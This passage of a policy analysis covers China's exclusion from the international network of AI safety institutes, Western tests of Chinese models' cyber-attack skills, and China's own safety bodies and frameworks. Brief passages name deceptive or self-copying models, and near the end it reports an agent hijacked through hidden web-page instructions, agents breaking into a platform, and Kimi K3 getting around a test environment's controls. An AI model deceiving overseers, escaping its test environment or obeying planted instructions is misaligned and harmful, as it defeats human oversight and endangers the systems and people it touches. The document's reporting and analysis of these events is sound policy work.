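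In the first two editions, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bengio decides the final wording, so a nominee listed in the report may not have accepted every sentence. For the interim edition, the evidence shows only that the Chinese government chose a scientist to take part, that he could comment on the draft, and that the report printed no objection from him. This makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as the work of an exclusive Western group, but it does not show that Chinese officials accept them. A summary approved by governments, as in the IPCC, would be much stronger evidence of that, though it might contain less.

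The allies gave up little by including China in the report. The report summarises published research, so the panel does not have to see secret test results, and the allies and China need to trust each other much less than they would for joint testing.

China also has a place in the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body with a stronger claim to represent the whole world. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, listed Song Haitao and Wang Jian among 40 candidates for the panel. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the panel has members from all five of the UN's regional groups and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio's team had already narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, leaving out subjects such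 as privacy, copyright and the environment, partly so that the two projects would complement each other.

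## The network of safety institutes formed without China

### The Seoul summit of May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with separate meetings for leaders and ministers, as at Bletchley. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of national leaders on the first day, and digital ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese government agreed to none of the summit's four main texts, although one Chinese company joined the commitments made by companies.

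| Text | Who agreed | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Ten countries and the European Union | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Seoul Declaration | The same ten countries and the European Union | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | Zhipu AI joined |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the European Union | Attended the meeting but did not sign |

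China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is the hardest to explain, because Chinese officials attended in person and took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The release does not list China among the signatories, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent reported that China had not joined. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024), however, wrote that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. The official list contradicts the claim about ministerial statements, and the claim about business statements may refer to companies such as Zhipu.

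The Bletchley Declaration had named the dangers of frontier AI. In Seoul, the ministers went further and promised to develop proposals, in time for the next summit in France, on the point at which those dangers become severe. As examples, they said a model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

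India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Statement, so support was not limited to like-minded countries. China attended the meeting but did not sign, which is stronger evidence of reluctance than its absence from the testing agreement, since Britain may never have offered it that agreement. Beijing may have disliked the idea of shared thresholds. It may also have objected to the ministers' promise to put into practice the leaders' Seoul Declaration, which China had had no chance to negotiate. Neither government explained the decision in public. The missing signature does not prove that China refused, since Brazil had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and did not sign in Seoul either.

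In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text published by the UK government, the ten countries and the European Union called for AI that would "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase missing from the Bletchley Declaration. They also supported putting the G7's code of conduct for developers into practice, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The smaller group could evidently agree on more political language, but this does not show that China had weakened the Bletchley text, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were also missing from the Seoul group.

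Zhipu's promise was the only Chinese commitment to come out of Seoul. The 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said they would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model. No Chinese company had joined the testing agreement six months earlier. The new promise was easier for Zhipu to make because it did not involve giving a foreign government access to anything. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) identified only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having published frameworks by November 2024. On that count, Zhipu was no further behind than most of the Western signatories, and the companies had until February 2025 to publish.

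### From Bletchley's second day to a network

The Network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement's parties were exactly the ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, and its opening sentence refers to that agreement.

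The governments said that the institutes might share information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models, exchange tests or write them jointly, monitor accidents and other harm, and promote security in research. The Statement sets no rule for membership beyond the words "key partners". The Network grew out of the meeting at Bletchley that China did not join, although on the previous day all the countries at the summit had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network.

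The United States launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having been a party to the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy, which were parties to it, took part only through the European Union. The American institute became the first chair.

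The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets out four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion. For inclusion, the members planned to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". They qualified each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share a particular result.

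Technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, according to a launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the American institute. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already published for anyone to download, on general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes when it should rely only on material it has been given. The purpose was to learn how to test together, and the main lesson was that small differences in method, such as slightly different settings, can change a model's scores. Governments need to solve that problem before they can rely on each other's tests, but solving it does not require secret information.

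The members and several foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, to help prevent fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. South Korea made the largest single pledge, $1.8 million a year for four years, though the $11 million total seems to include only the first year. None of the money was specifically for research on loss of control or biological misuse, which had worried the organisers at Bletchley.

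China could have contributed to much of this first programme without learning anything sensitive. Its internet regulator had already written rules on deepfakes, and its laboratories could download Llama as easily as anyone else's. The more sensitive work was happening outside the Network. On the same day, the United States government set up its own task force to test models for dangers to national security, which included members from the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency.

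### Chinese scientists in San Francisco

The American fact sheet said that "scientists from non-Network governments" would join the members in San Francisco. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, though China was not a formal member. The experts, whom the article does not name, came from institutions doing work similar to that of the safety institutes.

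Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had hinted at this in September, when she said officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who might come in terms of scientists". Her department apparently wanted to keep the Chinese state out of the Network but was willing to hear from Chinese researchers. China had been given a larger role at Bletchley, where one of its vice-ministers spoke at the opening session.

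### Why China was absent

The simplest explanation for China's absence is that nobody invited it to join. Elmgren and Guest reported this at the time of the launch in their ChinaTalk article *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Officials may still have discussed the matter in private, and DigiChina considered the background still unclear three months later. Observers have suggested several reasons why China was not invited.

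China had no official national body for AI safety when the network was founded in November 2024, but having one was not a condition of entry. Kenya and Australia had no institutes either, and both were invited. Australia announced its own only in November 2025, a year after it became a founding member. The lack of a national body did make China harder to deal with, because a foreign government had to work out for itself which of several organisations had influence in Beijing. Elmgren and Guest describe a contest over who should provide the national body. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local one, and both wanted theirs promoted to the national level.

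China may have lacked a safety institute partly because it expected the United States to block it from the network. Elmgren and Guest point out that it would have been embarrassing for China to copy a Western model to join a Western-led club and then fail to get in. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had publicly called for an institute in July 2024 so that China could take part in the growing network. In February 2025 China presented CnAISDA, a group of existing research institutions, as its counterpart to the institutes, so the lack of one was no longer much of an excuse for excluding China. In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members.

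The Network had not admitted any new members, so China's absence is weaker evidence than it seems that the members objected to China in particular. India, a democracy that had signed the Ministerial Statement, announced a safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the February 2026 summit, but it was not among the ten members either. After 2024 the members may have been unwilling to expand at all.

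Fear of leaks is a better reason for excluding China, though it applies more to what the Network might do later than to what it did at first. In a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Adan and colleagues give examples of information an institute might want to keep from rivals. An institute may know the design of a model it is testing, or have found better ways to draw out a model's hidden abilities. A rival could use both to build stronger systems. Results on cyberattacks may also reveal something about national security.

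But the allies were not planning to share such things freely among themselves either. Adan and colleagues advised them to share methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose governments already exchanged intelligence, and not to give all members access to unreleased models. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned that the institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. If the members did not trust one another with the most sensitive material, a Chinese official's presence would have put less of it at risk. It could still have made people more guarded, as Garfinkel and Heim had feared before Bletchley.

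American leadership probably mattered more. The United States organised the launch, chaired the Network and issued the invitations. Elmgren and Guest describe a "frosty attitude" in Washington towards engagement with China and thought the United States more likely than Britain to block its entry. CSIS had a different reason for wanting the United States to lead the Network. It expected the institutes to influence rules for advanced AI, above all the European Union's, and most of the companies that would have to follow them were American. By that reasoning, the United States wanted influence over its allies at least as much as distance from China. China was still not a member seven months after Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025, so American chairmanship was not the only barrier. According to CSIS, the Network worked by consensus or by members opting in, so a single government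 could probably keep a newcomer out without holding the chair.

Some Chinese writers have presented China's absence from the network as a choice. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, published by China Daily, the scholars Li and Li (2024) argued that China cared about safety but wanted to distance itself from a Western-centred effort to set global norms. They cited the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which supports the United Nations as the main place for governing AI, and a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution that more than 140 countries had supported. They also insisted that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it chose to stay out.

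Beijing's conduct fits the explanation that it was excluded better than the explanation that it chose to stay out. It has often called for the United Nations to take the lead, but Elmgren and Guest observe that in practice it has also shown a clear preference for a seat in smaller Western-led meetings. It attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. DigiChina reports that CnAISDA described itself as representing China in dialogue with research institutions around the world, which suggests that the government wanted contact with them. The main evidence on the other side is that China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, which suggests that it was more interested in attending than in accepting commitments.

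Several of these reasons probably contributed to China's exclusion. The Network's founders started from a group that had already met without China, the United States had no wish to add it, and China had no institute of its own, so nobody had to argue about including it. A Chinese preference for the United Nations may have made the exclusion easier for Beijing to accept, but there is little sign that it was a cause.

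### Proposals for partial membership

Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues proposed a middle course in which the Network would have three tiers of membership, as some other international organisations do. Government institutes would run it, and other participants would join particular projects and see only some of its material.

| Tier | Intended for | Rights | Possible place for China |
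|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate | Countries whose official safety work is new, or with whom core members are reluctant to work closely | Working groups, some resources, no vote | The Chinese government |
| Observer | Other governments, companies, universities and individuals | Particular projects, some resources, no formal part in decisions | Chinese laboratories, think tanks and scientists |

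As an associate, China could join where interests overlapped, and the core members would not have to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. The proposal cites Bletchley, where China attended only some meetings, as a precedent. If the members did not want the Chinese government involved, they could admit particular Chinese organisations as observers. Adan and colleagues suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a widely used platform for testing models and a set of tests that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank that runs its own tests of AI models. Admitting the academy would bring the Network closer to the Chinese state than admitting a university centre would, which would help with influence but make secrecy harder.

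The plan would rely on small working groups, each with a fixed task and a fixed end. One group might write a test of whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack, and another might collect good practices for reducing a risk. If cooperation with a Chinese laboratory went badly, the trouble would end with the project. Members could also hold separate meetings, which partly solves the problem that everyone in a meeting hears the same secrets. As with the separate limits in Gilligan's treaty, China's entry into one group would not reduce what the allies could do in another.

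The proposal also has weak points, several of which Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Core members might refuse to work with a rival in any tier. Companies might be less willing to let institutes test their models if they thought the results would be shared more widely. Countries with poorer computer security could leak what they received, even unintentionally. Formal tiers would also give absent countries an official rank where their status is now vague, which could offend a country that thought it deserved a higher one.

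The last objection seems particularly strong for China, which would have been an associate without a vote while smaller countries with far less AI development were core members. Chinese commentators had already called a one-day invitation to Bletchley discriminatory. But Beijing eventually accepted that invitation, and an associate would have had a larger role than the individual experts who went to San Francisco. There is no public evidence that the Network offered China a place in any tier, so nobody can tell whether it would have accepted.

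CSIS instead suggested that the Network admit countries that could show enough expertise and capacity to contribute. China would meet that standard more easily than some founding members, so members that wanted to exclude it would have to say openly that they were also judging trust. CSIS also suggested partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20. China belongs to the G20, so that partnership would give it an indirect connection to the Network, though hardly a part in the technical work.

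### New names and the same ten members

The two leading institutes changed soon after the launch. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (usually called UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that CAISI's priorities had also changed and that it would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CAISI changed its name again in October 2026.

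The renamed body's mission has made a Chinese partner harder to imagine. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems, including searching for backdoors (hidden ways into a system or triggers for harmful behaviour), protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. An institute with these instructions can still exchange technical notes with a Chinese laboratory, but it would struggle to justify to its own government writing standards with one.

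The Network also dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science behind AI testing. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and noted that the early consensus from San Diego reflected much of its own work. The American institute evidently still saw the Network as a place to promote its own approach, although measurement is a more neutral subject than safety and might have suited cooperation with China.

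The technical work has slowly grown more demanding. In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on how to test whether an AI agent leaks sensitive information or can be used in cyberattacks. A year later the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES after its new title, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to the automated evaluation of large language models. The guide begins with how testers should define what they want to find out and choose their tests accordingly.

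Because the guide is public, Chinese laboratories can follow it, so China has lost little knowledge so far by being excluded. It did lose a say in how the guide was written, and the China Daily had complained before Bletchley about China's lack of a say. The allies' loss is harder to see, but a method might be used more widely in China if Chinese testers had helped to write it.

Member institutes have had some contact with China outside the Network. Elmgren and Guest report that the British institute visited the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting. The Beijing institute, led by Yi Zeng, already shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI". Such a visit could help the two groups of scientists understand each other's work, but it did not make the Beijing institute a member of the Network. UK AISI (2026) listed the same ten members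 in July 2026, and none was Chinese.

### Testing Chinese models from outside

China's absence from these arrangements most visibly affects how Western institutes examine Chinese models. Leading American companies had agreed to let the American institute test their systems, in several cases before release. The institutes have no such public agreement with Chinese developers, but they can still test a Chinese model once anyone can download its weights.

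UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest usually needed an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

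The testers also let the models attack simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than an American model weaker than Opus 4.5. UK AISI was more cautious about this result than about the one from the short tasks, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the necessary skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders.

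UK AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In 2023, the RUSI commentary reported an estimate that Chinese language models were two to three years behind. The UK AISI figures and the 2023 estimate measure different things, but they suggest that the British ministers who wanted China at Bletchley because of its future abilities had a reasonable argument.

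American testers reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed about three weeks after the model's release, found that it was probably the most capable open model at the time. Its overall abilities were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was half a year older. NIST (2026) reported that it also seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting prompts meant to make it misbehave. That protection has limited value because someone running the model on their own computers can remove it.

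The testing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the reach and limits of outside testing. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the British and American institutes tested it together in the meantime. They scored how far it got towards exploiting each of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

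The difference was greatest at the hardest stage, where an attacker can make the browser run any code they choose. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the best comparison models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large gap in ability when the leading models have just improved quickly. UK AISI had warned that its own estimate did not show whether open models would match the leading models' recent jumps. The comparison slightly understates Kimi K3's relative risk to the public, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

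The institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way the model was hosted, so their overall estimate was less certain. The difficulty may have been that testing a model on someone else's servers means sending the questions there. An institute can agree with a friendly company on rules for handling the questions, but without an agreement it may have to delay sensitive tests until it can download the model and run it privately.

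Outside tests of a published model come too late for a developer such as Z.ai or Moonshot to fix a danger before release or hold the model back. UK AISI described the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to repair their systems, and the tests show roughly how much time they have.

Chinese membership of the Network would not have solved this by itself. Adan and colleagues thought American companies had opened their models to the American and British governments partly because those governments could put pressure on them. The Network has no such power, and by the same reasoning the Chinese government has the most influence over Z.ai and Moonshot. It might be more realistic for a Chinese body to test Chinese models before release, using methods that foreign institutes understood, and to tell those institutes about serious dangers. The allies would then have to trust a Chinese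 report on a model they could not yet examine, and the Chinese body would have to trust them with information about a weakness in a Chinese product. Developers would also have reason to hesitate while one of the institutes receiving the report was officially looking for backdoors in "adversary" systems.

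## China's safety policy and its own safety body after the summit

A Chinese body can test Chinese models and warn foreign institutes about them only if the Chinese government wants it to. In 2023 several participants in the GovAI workshop thought an invitation might influence China's AI policy while it was still taking shape. Since then a Chinese standards committee has published three versions of a national framework on AI safety, companies have made safety commitments, and leading research institutions have formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is hard to show that the summit caused any of this.

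### The claim that inclusion gave safety work standing

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest case that it did. The study, for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue that international forums and publications that included senior Chinese figures "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority". Their two examples are the Bletchley summit and the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Chinese academics signed in May 2023.

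In their account, some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks before the summit. At Bletchley, Chinese scientists and officials encountered the new British and American institutes. A few experts with good connections abroad and in the Chinese government then wanted a Chinese counterpart so that China could join the international discussion. Over the next 15 months they created one that also suited China's domestic politics.

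Singer and colleagues call safety only a "potential" priority and rank it below economic growth. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. They also found that by June 2025 this activity had not yet produced substantial safety policy inside China, especially on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

The claim also covers two different events, the summit and the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a private American organisation, had published five months earlier. Chinese scientists did not need a British invitation to sign the statement. Even if the study is right about the combined effect, it does not show how much of it came from the summit.

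### A coalition presented in Paris

CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its main public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, who described it as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes.

DigiChina found eight member institutions listed on the body's website. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Three specialise in AI or computer science: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The others are the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last surprised Singer and colleagues, because it works mostly on industrial development and has done little on AI. They suggested it might be there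 to provide administrative support, or to represent developers in a group otherwise made up of safety experts.

The list leaves out the rival local institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. By choosing a coalition, the government avoided having to name a winner.

CnAISDA's legal standing is unclear. DigiChina saw no sign that it was a formal government office, though the state supervises all its members. Fu wrote that it had government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the three researchers who wrote the Carnegie study, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, later confirmed this in public. The researchers still found no dedicated staff or separate budget after its first summer. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

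CnAISDA's website was only in English, which fits its stated purpose of speaking for China abroad. The organization's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris proposes a system in which the United Nations is the central platform and safety institutes around the world discuss common risks and share good practice. It also proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". CnAISDA went further on this point than the governments at Bletchley, whose Declaration had called the possible harm catastrophic but had not mentioned extinction. The proposal came from a group of institutions and did not bind anyone, including the Chinese government.

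The same document calls for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu defended open models in a newspaper article at about the same time. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Neither text explains how to curb the spread of a dangerous model once its developer has published it.

### Comparison with the British institute

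| Function | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New organisation inside government | Coalition of eight existing institutions |
| Resources | £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff | No separate staff or budget found in 2025 |
| Testing models | Runs its own tests, some of them before release | Runs none, though at least three members do |
| Research | Has its own programme, including how a developer could argue that a model is safe | Has no research team of its own |
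| Work abroad | Joint tests with allies, coordination of the Network | Main purpose, but from outside the Network |

The figures for the British institute come from Singer and colleagues. They show that CnAISDA is much closer to being a counterpart in diplomacy than in technical work. A British official who wants to discuss biological risks now has an obvious Chinese organisation to contact, but the people who reply will be from Tsinghua or another member. CnAISDA also cannot order a company to hand over a model.

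Like China, Canada, France and India built their institutes from existing organisations. Three of CnAISDA's members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, test models themselves. According to the Carnegie study, some of these tests check for answers that could damage China's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The study found their quality sometimes hard to judge.

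In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, published a detailed method for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Inspect is one of the few specific pieces of work that can be traced from an institute announced around the summit to a laboratory in China. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, noticed that both the risks covered and the methods used had moved closer to those of British and American testers.

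Some Chinese safety tests are still voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first round of 2026 assessments. Voluntary tests are useful to developers that want to show their models are safe, but they are unlikely to catch developers that would rather not be tested.

CnAISDA has had some role within China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, such warnings had come mostly from scientists.

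### Statements about frontier risk

Official Chinese texts on AI safety are easy to misread because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. DigiChina notes that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before an international AI safety community had really formed. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for several years, adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The goal appears near public dangers such as pandemics, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. The plenum may have had frontier risk in mind, but the wording is ambiguous.

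The national framework is much clearer. A standards committee called TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first version appeared on 9 September 2024, ten months after Bletchley. It covered bias and misinformation, as well as easier access to biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over advanced systems. The second version followed a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

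The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that have begun to optimise and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Preventing loss of control is part of one of the framework's five principles, but the opening statement of those principles makes AI innovation and development the first task.

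*Framework 3.0* also covers risks that few Western texts would count as AI safety issues. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean analysis, found that the framework treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies, and that it includes threats to ideological security. The same analysis describes an appendix on AI agents with practical advice for organisations, which should give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use.

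China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much agreement into such documents. It argues that the party's political goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do, and that some of what the state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a good reason to compare the particular dangers that documents address rather than their use of the word "safety".

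### Duties on developers

The Carnegie article describes the second version of the framework as "not a binding regulatory document". China's foreign ministry said the third version sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

| Text | Main dangers covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Mostly politically sensitive content | Binding |
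| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Biological and chemical misuse, loss of human control | Voluntary |
| Companies' commitments, December 2024 | Frontier risks, much as in the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Loss of control, abuse of open models | Voluntary |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Some general requirements for developers |
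| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improving models, risks from agents | Recommendations |
| National standard on agent safety | Risks from AI agents | To be mandatory, still in drafting in September 2026 |

The policy on agents comes closest to creating a duty to deal with loss of control. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued it together. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. A duty to improve is hard to enforce without a specified level of protection. The planned mandatory standard could set that level, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

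Other binding rules have been slow to appear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported no rush to pass a general AI law in 2025, and noted that the final versions of the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. In October 2026 it was still reporting on draft laws written by experts. None of the duties described so far clearly requires a Chinese company to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons, or to withhold a model that fails such a test.

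In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, acknowledged some of the gaps. He told the state radio broadcaster CNR (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests for corrupted training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert said in the same report that the new framework combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. That would be a serious system if regulators made it compulsory.

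The companies' commitments are also voluntary. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely resemble those that Zhipu and 15 other companies had made in Seoul. CnAISDA issued a slightly expanded version in July 2025, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was no longer among the signatories. AI Frontiers reported a few months later that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the original Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

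Some companies appear to have done more since then. Concordia AI reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. No commitment at Bletchley required these steps, but both could reduce risk.

### What else could explain the change

Chinese concern about dangerous AI predates the summit. Fu Ying led work on principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019. In 2021 the directors of two state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, according to Elmgren and Guest. The same year, an advisory body to the science ministry published norms calling for AI to always remain under human control. Xue Lan, later one of CnAISDA's leaders, chaired the body.

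President Xi Jinping used almost the same words in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, quotes this speech and one that Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave to the Security Council in July 2023. Zhang said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to press a stop button. He spoke two months before Britain confirmed China's invitation, so Bletchley can't have introduced Beijing to the idea of losing control of AI.

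Unofficial dialogues between scientists offer another route. Fu's centre at Tsinghua had long held talks with American think tanks about AI and national security. Andrew Yao helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings. Such meetings are hard to separate from the summit because some people took part in several of these activities. Yi Zeng, for example, signed the extinction statement, chaired a roundtable at Bletchley and appeared among CnAISDA's experts. Any of these could have increased his influence in Beijing, or he could have been chosen for them because he was already influential.

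Domestic politics explains better than the summit does why China has placed so few duties on AI developers. In 2023 China softened its draft rules on generative AI because it wanted economic growth after the pandemic. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 gave the government another reason to encourage the country's developers.

Domestic events also help to explain the more recent interest in agents. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw, an AI agent, leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance soon afterwards, as AI Safety in China reported. The policy on agents followed in May. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the controls of a British test environment. On 1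 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Beijing would have had reason to worry about these incidents even if it had not gone to Bletchley.

Competition with the United States makes Beijing reluctant to slow its own companies, but it also makes American models look dangerous. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He concluded that China should strengthen AI security generally. Fear of a rival can lead a government to that conclusion even if nothing its diplomats agreed with that rival persuaded it.

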